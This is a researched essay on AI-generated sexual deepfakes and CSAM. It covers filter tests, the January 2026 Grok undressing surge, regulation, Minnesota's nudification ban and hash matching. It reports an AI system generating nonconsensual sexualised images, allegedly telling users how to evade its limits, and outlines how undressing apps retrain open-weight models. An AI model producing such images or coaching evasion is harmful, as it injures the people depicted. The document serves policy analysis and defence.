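A filter that sometimes fails can still hinder someone making a weapon, because the process takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Someone with a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step would have a 0.6 percent chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process. The model treats the steps as independent, and a patient attacker could look for the missing ones elsewhere. An image filter lacks this advantage because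 making a fake nude takes only one success.

### Asking image generators to undress people

There is less evidence on image generators, and most of it comes from journalists. In January 2026, Reuters reporters asked several chatbots to sexualise photos of people and told the chatbots that those people had not consented. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined to produce any images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases in the first round, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*, and in 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, as Malwarebytes reported. The Independent noted that the reporters asked for revealing clothes and humiliating poses but never for full nudity.

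All four companies could have built the same checks, so the gap between them probably reflects what each was willing to refuse more than what the technology allows. The gap doesn't show that the stricter services always refuse. Even if the reporters had tried all 43 second-round prompts on each rival and been refused every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. The reporters also asked openly. A month earlier, WIRED had reported in *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* that users were getting Gemini and ChatGPT to do this despite their guardrails.

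In June 2026, WIRED tested prompts that asked for sexualised scenes of celebrities in captivity but did not involve undressing a photo. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one and fulfilled another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. None of these tests used enough prompts to give a reliable failure rate or measured how many harmless edits the same services refuse, but they suggest that the better services stop most people who ask plainly.

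### Why developers cannot test for CSAM

For sexual images of children, even this kind of evidence is missing. Testers can legally read a dangerous answer that gets past a weapons filter, but if they get past a CSAM filter, they have made CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that people checking AI products risked committing an offence if a test accidentally produced criminal imagery. Most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For example, a developer can check that its prompt classifier blocks a list of written requests without letting the model generate anything, but this doesn't show what the model would produce if the classifier missed one. As a result, developers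 cannot identify when their safeguards fail, the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote in the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025).

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain criminal charges. Testers could then check whether a system can produce prohibited material and examine models that may have been adapted to produce it. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) adds that ministers could allow them to possess "CSA image generators", models optimised for making child abuse images, which the same Act bans for everyone else. Authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The defence can also cover tests for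 NCII and extreme pornography.

The authorised group will be small and closely supervised. AISI expects the conditions to prevent leaks of test material and to protect the wellbeing of the people who have to look at it. A memorandum to the UK Parliament argues that testers who seriously breach the conditions may need to face a criminal fine.

Nobody can use the defence yet. The power to make the regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but Mai and colleagues wrote in November that the scheme was not yet operational. The United States has no comparable exemption. So no developer can publish a block rate for CSAM like the 95 percent for chemical weapons, although the case for prevention is least disputed for CSAM. Once the British tests begin, they will help most with hosted models. AISI warns that pre-release checks cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders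 run on their own machines.

### Altering the photo instead of the model

Every safeguard described so far depends on a company wanting its model to refuse. Some researchers have instead tried to protect the photograph itself, so that it is harder to edit even with a tool that has no filters. Before posting a picture, its owner runs it through software that changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. These changes are meant to disrupt an editing model's calculations and spoil the result.

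Developers of these methods had tested them on harmless edits, such as putting a person in a new setting. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four of them against nudification in *BODYBENCH*. To avoid undressing real people, they generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who do not exist, varying gender, nationality and background. They applied each protection to the pictures, had an editing model try to produce a nude, and used software to measure the nudity in the result. A score of 1 means the protection prevented all detectable nudity, and 0 means it prevented none.

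One method, AdvPaint, scored 0.951, but only when the protection was tailored to the exact part of the picture that the editor later changed, which a photo's owner cannot know in advance. When the edit did not match that part exactly, AdvPaint's score fell, in most cases to below 0.4. Even with an exact match, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored 0.33 and 0.42, below the 0.49 of unprotected photos. The fourth method, DiffVax, did somewhat better in some settings, largely by covering the picture in visible noise.

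The score may be slightly too harsh because it counts only nudity. Every method except DiffVax also made the edited person much harder for face-recognition software to match with the original, and a nude that nobody can link to the victim does her less harm. Qiwei and colleagues measured this effect but consider it insufficient if the body remains sexualised. In other ways the test favoured the protections, since it used the older editing model for which earlier researchers had developed and tested them, and it included no attempts to remove them first.

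The study also explains why earlier results looked better. Researchers had usually judged success by how much the pixels of the edited picture changed, but two standard measures of this kind had almost no correlation with whether the protection prevented nudity (−0.16 and −0.18). A picture can change a lot in colour and background and still show a naked body. Even a method that passed a better test would protect only photos that their owners had treated before posting, not those already online or those a classmate takes.

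## What happened when Grok's image limits were added in January 2026

Company tests and reporters' experiments don show how much a filter achieves once millions of people use a tool. The closest thing to a field test came when X let users edit photos with Grok and, about two weeks later, added limits on undressing people. Several outside groups were counting the images at the time. But this wasn't a planned experiment, and other things changed along with the limits.

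### From launch to limits

X introduced the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. A user could reply to a stranger's post, tag @Grok and ask for a change to the photo. Grok posted the result publicly, so the victim's followers could see the edited picture immediately. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

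Musk at first talked about punishment rather than prevention, writing that people who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 9 January (8 January in the Times's account), X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that the ban on such edits applied worldwide, whereas X blocked newly generated pictures of the same kind only where they were illegal.

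### How many images Grok made

From 31 December to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, a 14-fold rise from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues took these figures, which include harmless images, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. To find out how many were sexual, the reporters used one AI model to identify images of women and another to judge the content, and checked a selection by hand.

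The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, instead took a random sample and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's raw counts.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
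| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% (12,995 images) |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Appearing to show children | No separate count | 101 in the sample, or about 23,000 overall |

The two totals differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The Times left out men and made a deliberately conservative estimate. CCDH included men and children, covered two more days, and counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. A man in swimming trunks would therefore appear in CCDH's total but not in the Times's. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, because a sample of 20,000 estimates a share of 65 percent to within about one percentage point. The estimate for children is much rougher because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Even if CCDH judged every age correctly, the true total could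 plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither total separates consensual from nonconsensual images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its figure combines images of undressed strangers, invented people, and users who edited their own photos. The Times's models also analyzed only the images. This limitation matters less for the images of children, who cannot consent to them.

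X and xAI also sent more reports of suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, the US reporting centre. The number rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. These reports aren't limited to Grok's output, and companies may look harder for such material during a scandal, so the increase is weak evidence of how many images Grok made.

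### Before and after the limits

The best comparison comes from the research group AI Forensics. About half of the images in its first sample, from 25 December to 1 January, showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. The group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share had fallen below 10 percent by 13–14 January. The number of revealing images must have fallen by a larger proportion than the share, because the paywall had significantly reduced Grok's total output. If the total had halved, for example, a drop in the share from 50 to 10 percent would mean 90 percent fewer revealing images.

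The timing makes it difficult to say which measure was responsible. AI Forensics took its second reading on the very day X announced the stricter limits and the day before. Either X had already switched them on, or much of the fall came from something else. There were several other candidates:

- The paywall turned away casual users, who may have made most of the bikini requests.
- Publicity first attracted people to the craze and may later have scared them off, since governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations.
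- Several countries banned Grok altogether, as LexisNexis reports, which removed some users whatever the filter did.
- Crazes fade, and this one was two weeks old.

Grok's separate app and website offer a partial comparison with X, because they used the same company's image tools and received the same bad publicity but weren't covered by the limits. AI Forensics found that people could still use them to make far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January it was still finding Grok images of people who appeared to be minors. Apple and Google kept the app in their stores, although they had removed similar undressing apps from other developers. So demand remained, and xAI could still meet it. But nobody published comparable counts for the app before and after 14 January, so it isn't clear how much of the decline on X would have happened without the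 limits.

The change in Grok's responses is more direct evidence. After the second set of limits, Conger and colleagues found that Grok on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A paywall or a fading craze would reduce the number of requests but wouldn't make Grok ignore them. The limits therefore probably had a large effect on the crudest requests, but users who worded theirs slightly differently could still get similar images. The Reuters tests described earlier, in which Grok complied with most requests to sexualise a photo, also show that the protection was far from complete.

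Even a partial effect would have been large at this scale. If X had launched the feature with the limits in place, and they had reduced the sexualised share by four-fifths from the first day, Grok would have made about 2.4 million fewer of the 3 million images in CCDH's estimate. If the limits caused only half of that reduction, they would still have prevented about 1.2 million images.

### The pictures already posted

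Blocking new edits did not remove the images Grok had already made. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January. Grok had made all of them by 8 January, so they had been available for at least a week. If the sample is typical, about 6,700 such images were still up. In one of the 29, a user had asked Grok to alter a selfie a child had taken before school to show her in a bikini. Even after a post was gone, CCDH could open the image through its direct web address.

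The other 72 images do not imply a recoverable share of 71 percent, because people could see and copy them before they disappeared.

Adults who complained had mixed results at best. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported two edited pictures of her and never received a response. In a lawsuit filed on 18 November, the writer Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that X hid the images she reported from her while other users could still see them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). If that is true, she would have thought the pictures were gone.

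### New abuse or abuse that had moved

If the people using Grok had previously used nudifiers, X may have added little harm by offering the feature, and the later limits may have prevented little. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh collected the most useful figures on this. She found that over 24 hours on 5–6 January, @Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, while the other top five websites for such images averaged 79, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

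That wording leaves it unclear whether 79 is the average per site or the total for all five. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the total, which would mean Grok produced 85 times as many images as the five sites together. If it is the average, the sites together produced 395 an hour and Grok produced 17 times as many. Either way, if everyone on those sites had moved to X and kept making images at the same rate, they would account for at most 6 percent of Grok's images.

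The comparison does understate the older sites' output relative to Grok's. It probably misses pictures that people make with a nudifier and keep or send privately, which could far outnumber the ones they publish. It also compares undressed images from those sites with a broader category of Grok images that includes bikinis. Grok typically refused to produce full nudity on X, so anyone who wanted a nude still had a reason to go elsewhere.

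Easy access looks like the better explanation for most of the volume. In August 2025, Grok's image tool was a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). X then put free editing next to every photo on a social network, where there was already an audience. Most of the people who used it had probably never looked for a nudifier before, since it is unlikely that so many existing nudifier users all switched to Grok in the same week.

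For some victims, though, Grok added to existing abuse. One influencer told Bloomberg that websites had finally begun to take down fake nudes of her when Grok was used to make many more. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that non-consensual AI images on the platform go well beyond Grok, and says X blocked his organisation's research into them.

Nobody has measured how many users switched to the Grok app or to other tools after 14 January. But if most of the January users made fake undressed images of strangers only because it was easy to do, few of them probably looked for a replacement, and refusals would have prevented a good deal of abuse rather than shifting it elsewhere.

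### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later it determined that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom also warned that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. This left a gap in oversight of Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics had found the most explicit material.

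Ofcom then announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and its handling of reports and complaints. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law, but promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

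EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, so X should have considered Grok's risks before the damage was done. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". On 3 December the European Commission still hadn't finished its investigation. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the ones it had. The case supports her doubts about another rule, since X released the feature without adequate limits even though the existing duty already applied.

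In the United States, Baltimore sued xAI in March for promoting Grok as safe, according to Reuters' *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'* (2026), and victims have brought their own claims for damages. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, according to Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). Their lawsuits mainly target SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI.

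Oregon and Virginia both allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. If the court agrees, Oregon could hold a developer responsible for a missing filter without finding the users who exploited it. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, compared with $2,500 in Virginia. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic as a separate violation, so the total penalty may not depend much on how many people's photos Grok altered.

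xAI blames users who it says deliberately broke its rules and worked around its protections. In July, it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). According to Silverman, the company also says that classifiers now check every prompt before Grok makes an image and every output afterwards.

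The states allege that Grok can still produce non-consensual sexual images and tells users how to get around its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The courts have not ruled on these claims. Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before filing and got inconsistent results, which suggests that its filters still let some requests through.

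## The costs of refusal and the tools that do not refuse

Critics can say, with some truth, that refusal blocks both too much and too little. A filter strict enough to stop most fake nudes will also stop some people who have good reasons to work with nude images, and it does nothing about undressing tools whose owners want to profit from fake nudes.

### Who gets refused

The most precise figures come from Anthropic's weapons filters, the latest of which refused about one exchange in 2,000. A low average can hide a much higher refusal rate for a small group. Suppose an image service wrongly refuses 500 of a million harmless requests, which is the same rate. If people who work with nudity for a living make 1,000 of those requests and receive half of the refusals, the service refuses one in four of their requests, compared with about one in 4,000 for everyone else.

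Refusals probably affect people with legitimate reasons to request nude or partly nude images. A nurse preparing a leaflet on breast self-examination needs pictures of breasts. A painter may want a reference for a reclining figure, a sex worker may want to advertise with edited photos of herself, and a cartoonist may want to show a vain politician without his shirt. The researchers who tested photo protections on invented adults needed an editing model that would produce nudes, because otherwise they could not have measured the protections' effect. A classifier will mistake many of these requests for abuse. Because these people make such requests week after week, a service that suspends accounts after repeated refusals will suspend some of them too.

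Much of this burden is avoidable. The nurse and the painter don't need any real person's likeness, so a filter that blocks all nudity refuses their requests without protecting anyone from NCII. A service with many young users may have other reasons to block nudity. A filter that looks for real people would let most of their requests through, although it would make mistakes when an invented face resembled a real person's.

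The sex worker is a harder case because the service can't verify that she has consented. It could ask for identity documents and a live selfie, but that is a lot to ask of someone who works under a stage name. Protecting other people harms her and the cartoonist through false refusals.

### Why courts distrust prior restraint

When a government blocks expression before it occurs, lawyers call it prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down newspapers they considered malicious or scandalous. The publisher could still face a libel suit for what he printed, but the state could not silence him in advance.

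There are practical reasons to distrust censorship before publication. A court that punishes someone for publishing first holds a trial, about words people have already read. A censor decides before the public has seen the work and mostly hears complaints about what he let through, so he learns to cut too much. An AI filter has the same faults and often allows no appeal.

American judges have occasionally accepted prior restraint when the feared harm was bad enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear annihilation. Later that year a newspaper printed similar material, and the government dropped the case because the information was already public.

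The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies, so a company can refuse to draw a naked senator much as a print shop can turn down a job. This argument for allowing refusals is correct under American law. It is also reasonably fair while refused users have other lawful tools, but less so if a handful of companies supply nearly every tool and copy each other's rules. The argument no longer applies when a government orders the refusal, which Minnesota has come close to doing.

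### Minnesota's ban on nudification

One man had made fake sexual images of three women who testified for the ban in February 2026, and of dozens of others, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He had been the best friend of one woman's husband for 20 years. One witness was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she didn't know where the images were. Another missed two months of work and went into debt. Legislators then passed the ban by 197 votes to 1.

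The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits the owner of a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. Nudifying means showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable viewer would believe it belonged to that person. The law also prohibits advertising such a service. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their losses, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill to use.

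Fortune (2026) called Minnesota's law against nudification tools the first of its kind in the United States. Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of such tools, as MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* notes, but Minnesota banned the technology outright.

The penalties apply only after an image is generated, so this is not prior restraint in the classic sense. But they give developers a strong incentive to block many requests in advance. Suppose a harmless photo edit is worth ten cents to the company and each nude it fails to block costs it $500,000. The company would then be better off refusing any request with more than a one-in-five-million chance of producing one. If the state pursued only one violation in 1,000, the cut-off would rise to about one in 5,000, which is still strict.

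### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, it argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad. A law is overbroad when it forbids so much protected speech, compared with what the state may properly forbid, that a court strikes down the whole thing. A company can win this way even if some pictures made with its own product deserve no protection.

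Its first example is pictures that contain no nudity. Minnesota took its definition of "intimate part" from its law on sexual offences, where the term includes the inner thigh and the buttocks, so a picture of someone in swimwear may count. The state accepts this. Its lawyers argue that a competitive swimmer chose to appear in a Speedo, while a fully clothed man whose picture a stranger alters to show him in one did not. I think this describes the injury fairly, and the Grok bikini pictures illustrate it.

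The company also objects that the law has no exception for political, medical or artistic work, and gives the example of a politician depicted as a shirtless strongman. The state replies that satire is already exempt because a reasonable viewer would not believe it, and that the satirist could use Photoshop instead. The second reply weakens the first, since nobody would need Photoshop if the law already exempted satire.

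The ban looks weakest on consent, because it applies even if the person in the photo asked for the picture. The state replies that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. But a woman who has had a mastectomy and wants to see what a reconstructed breast might look like can't photograph it, and software that made the picture from her photo would arguably break the law.

A consent exception would have to require services to verify consent, which would again mean collecting documents and a selfie. If a tick box were enough, every undressing app would add one. Lawmakers heard that fewer than half of such apps in one study asked whether the person pictured had agreed.

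Finally, xAI objects that a company is liable even if it forbids nudification and works hard to prevent it. Minnesota's lawyers point out that xAI reports suspending 50,000 accounts in 2026 alone, so it can hardly claim ignorance. The suspensions show that xAI knows about the problem in general, but they don't answer the objection that a firm with an excellent filter would owe as much for a rare miss as a firm with no filter.

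Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has little sympathy for xAI but thinks the ban is pretty clearly unconstitutional. He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2020. That law covered only intentional sharing without consent and had seven exemptions, including for medical treatment, research and matters of public interest. The court relied on these limits, almost all of which the new ban lacks. Masnick also stresses that CSAM was already illegal, so the state can't justify the ban's full breadth by pointing to children.

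Minnesota's broadest defence is that the ban regulates a tool, not speech. If the courts agree, the ban has to pass only a moderate test, under which it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If they decide that the ban targets content, the state has to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

Either way, the state must explain why downstream remedies are not enough, and its case is strong. Removal and prosecution depend on someone finding the image and identifying its maker, and more than half of victims don't know who made the image of them. The state's lawyers compare relying on these remedies to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of fixing the leak. They also argue that the injury occurs when the image is created, before anyone shares it. If that is correct, remedies that apply only to sharing miss part of the harm.

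### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on the free-speech question. On 31 July and again on 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment. His ruling depended on irreversibility, because a court will normally suspend a law early only if the challenger would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. Frank doubted that xAI faced such harm, because it had waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

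On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports, so it is a poor guide to how the judges will rule.

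Minnesota's ban on AI nudification had been in force for two months when the September ruling came. Grok had changed in Minnesota before the ruling, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. xAI has also acknowledged that it can switch off this kind of editing selectively. A single state can evidently make a large company refuse within weeks, but an anonymous operator abroad with no assets in Minnesota has much less reason to comply.

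### Britain and the European Union

British law targets users as well as tools. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence has been in force since February 2026, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone shared the image. Because the offence requires a lack of consent, it doesn't cover the sex worker who edits her own photos, so it avoids the worst defect of Minnesota's law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also bans CSA image generators.

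If the authorities can reach the supplier, they can enforce a ban on tools without knowing who typed the request, which they cannot do with an offence aimed at users. The EU's ban on nudification tools is only days old, so it is too early to judge its results.

### How an undressing app is put together

These apps keep appearing partly because an operator has to build very little. Most of the technologies that Ding and colleagues map are available to anyone.

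Image generators that do not refuse are usually built on an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Anyone can download the model and retrain it on pictures they choose, or attach a small add-on model that steers it towards a certain kind of image or a certain person's face. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, cites a count of more than 34,000 downloadable variants meant to produce images of identifiable people. Ninety-six percent of these variants targeted women.

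People share code and models through developer platforms such as GitHub and Civitai, and learn to use them in online communities. The GitHub page of DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, directed users who needed technical help to MrDeepFakes, a site that also hosted the resulting videos. An operator can put a simple website in front of a working model, so that a customer can upload a yearbook photo and get a fake nude within minutes.

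The operator relies on search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors to find customers and charge them, because he can't easily build a way to do this himself. These companies are often large firms with legal departments and reputations to protect, which makes them better targets for pressure than the operator. American attorneys general have already written to search engines and payment processors about such tools. Minnesota's ban on advertising also targets the operator's ability to find customers.

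Losing a payment processor doesn't necessarily put an operator out of business. Buyers of custom celebrity fakes already pay in cryptocurrency, according to Louk. But the operator would probably lose customers like a 14-year-old with a bank card and no crypto wallet. Removing one model from a developer platform probably achieves less, because everyone who downloaded it still has it and can upload it somewhere else.

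The available traffic figures are large but old. An estimated 24 million people visited nudification websites in September 2023. In the first half of 2024, 16 such sites received 200 million visits, or about two million per site each month, according to figures submitted to Minnesota's legislature. Visits don't measure how many images were made, and one person may visit many times. Ding and colleagues describe a multi-million-dollar economy. Of 20 apps in one survey that Louk cites, seven put a visible mark on their pictures and removed it only for customers on the most expensive plan, so some buyers evidently pay extra for a picture that could pass as real.

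### Whether refusal is pointless

A large developer might ask what it achieves by refusing if people can reach an undressing site in a few minutes. The traffic figures support that doubt, because those millions of visitors went to services built on retrained open models, which did not need the big companies' hosted image generators. The market grew despite those companies' refusals.

The other tools do ask more of the user, though, and some ask a lot more.

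| Route to a fake nude | What the user needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Image editor on a social network | A photo, one sentence and a few seconds | The developer's filter |
| Undressing website | To find a site, send the photo to strangers and often pay | Pressure on search, advertising, app stores and payments |
| Open-weight model at home | A suitable computer, some software and the right add-on model | Almost nothing after the download |
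| Editing by hand | Time and real skill | The user's own limits |

Someone who has already decided to humiliate a particular girl can easily switch from a social network to an undressing website. One witness in Minnesota said that a 12-year-old could make a fake in the time it takes to walk between classes. But having to find a site and pay a stranger may be enough to deter someone who is merely bored. The January surge on X suggests that a great many people are in this second group.

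A comparison over a longer period leads to the same conclusion. In 2019, DeepNude had about 95,000 active users. Four years later, nudification sites had about 250 times as many monthly visitors. This ratio is only a rough indication, because active users and monthly visitors are different measures and the pictures had also become more convincing. But ease of use probably contributed to the growth.

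Refusal can be worthwhile even if most refused abusers switch to other tools. The earlier refusal threshold was 0.2 percent for a harm that remedies can half undo. If 90 percent of refused abusers get an equally harmful picture elsewhere, while refused honest users give up, the threshold rises to about 2 percent. The increase matters for borderline requests, such as an ambiguous beach photo, but not for a plain instruction to undress the woman in an uploaded picture, where the chance of abuse is far above 2 percent. Even if only half of such requests were abusive, refusing them would be worthwhile unless more than 99.8 percent of the abusers succeeded elsewhere.

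The assumption that honest users give up also overstates the harm of refusal. A painter or satirist who knows Photoshop has a lawful substitute too, so the existence of other tools reduces the harm of false refusals as well as the benefit of refusing. False refusals do more harm to the nurse, who has no such skill.

The picture a user gets elsewhere after a refusal is sometimes less harmful than the one refused. Grok posted its edits under the victim's own photo, where her followers could see them. An undressing site gives the picture only to the customer, and some customers never share it. But Grok on X mostly stopped short of full nudity, and the sites do not, so a user who switches may get a worse picture.

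The objection is strongest against open-weight models that people run at home. The owner of a hosted model can add safeguards later or cut off access, as Louk points out, but nobody can switch off a published model unless its developer built in a way to do so. The best opportunity to prevent harm is before publication, when the developer can remove sexual images and pictures of children from the training data. But Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate CSAM after such filtering, and filtering does nothing about the versions already on people's computers. A picture made on one of those computers need not pass through any filter, and the first company that can stop it is usually the platform where its maker uploads it.

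## Blocking known images by hash matching

A platform usually cannot tell whether the person in an uploaded picture consented, but it can check whether anyone has already reported the same picture. In hash matching, the platform computes a short code from the upload and compares it with the codes of known harmful images. Companies and charities can share these codes without sharing the images, according to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). This is essential for CSAM because every extra copy adds to the harm.

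### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ is a perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019 for anyone to use. The software directory pkg.go.dev describes a version that works in five steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to shades of grey.
3. Blur it and shrink it again, to 64 × 64, which removes fine detail.
4. Measure how strongly the picture contains each of 256 broad wave patterns of light and dark. One pattern might be bright at the top and dark at the bottom. The mathematical tool for this is the discrete cosine transform.
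5. Find the median of the 256 strengths, then write 1 for each pattern above it and 0 for the others.

Software compares two pictures by counting the positions where their codes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), PDQ's developers consider 30 or fewer differences a confident match, while two randomly chosen codes should differ in 128 places on average.

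An invented example with eight patterns instead of 256 shows the last step and the comparison.

| Picture | Strengths of the eight patterns | Median | Code | Differences from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, −4, 2, 7, −1, −6, 5, −3 | 0.5 | 10110010 | 0 |
| Resaved copy | 9, −3, 0, 7, 1, −6, 5, −4 | 0.5 | 10011010 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 6, −5, −2, 4, 8, 1, −7, 3 | 2 | 10011001 | 4 |

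Resaving changed some strengths slightly, so the third and fifth patterns crossed the median. If the software allows up to two differences, it matches the copy but not the unrelated picture.

Eight bits would be far too few in practice, because about a quarter of unrelated pairs would match by chance. Two random 256-bit codes usually differ in about 112 to 144 bits, and almost never in as few as 30. The codes of real pictures are less random. Two photos of mostly blank wall can have similar codes, so PDQ also gives each picture a quality score that flags those with too little detail.

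### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, produces a completely different code if one pixel changes, an effect that Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) calls an avalanche. Two different files hardly ever get the same code, but matching fails as soon as an app compresses a picture or converts it to another format. Many apps do this automatically, so exact matching misses copies that nobody has tried to disguise.

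PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, tolerates small changes to an image, as PDQ does, but calculates its code differently. It divides the picture into squares and records how sharply the brightness changes within each one, producing a 1,152-bit code. Companies need a licence to use PhotoDNA, while anyone can download and inspect PDQ. According to Ofcom, keeping a hashing method secret makes it harder to attack, but public scrutiny could help to reduce its mistakes.

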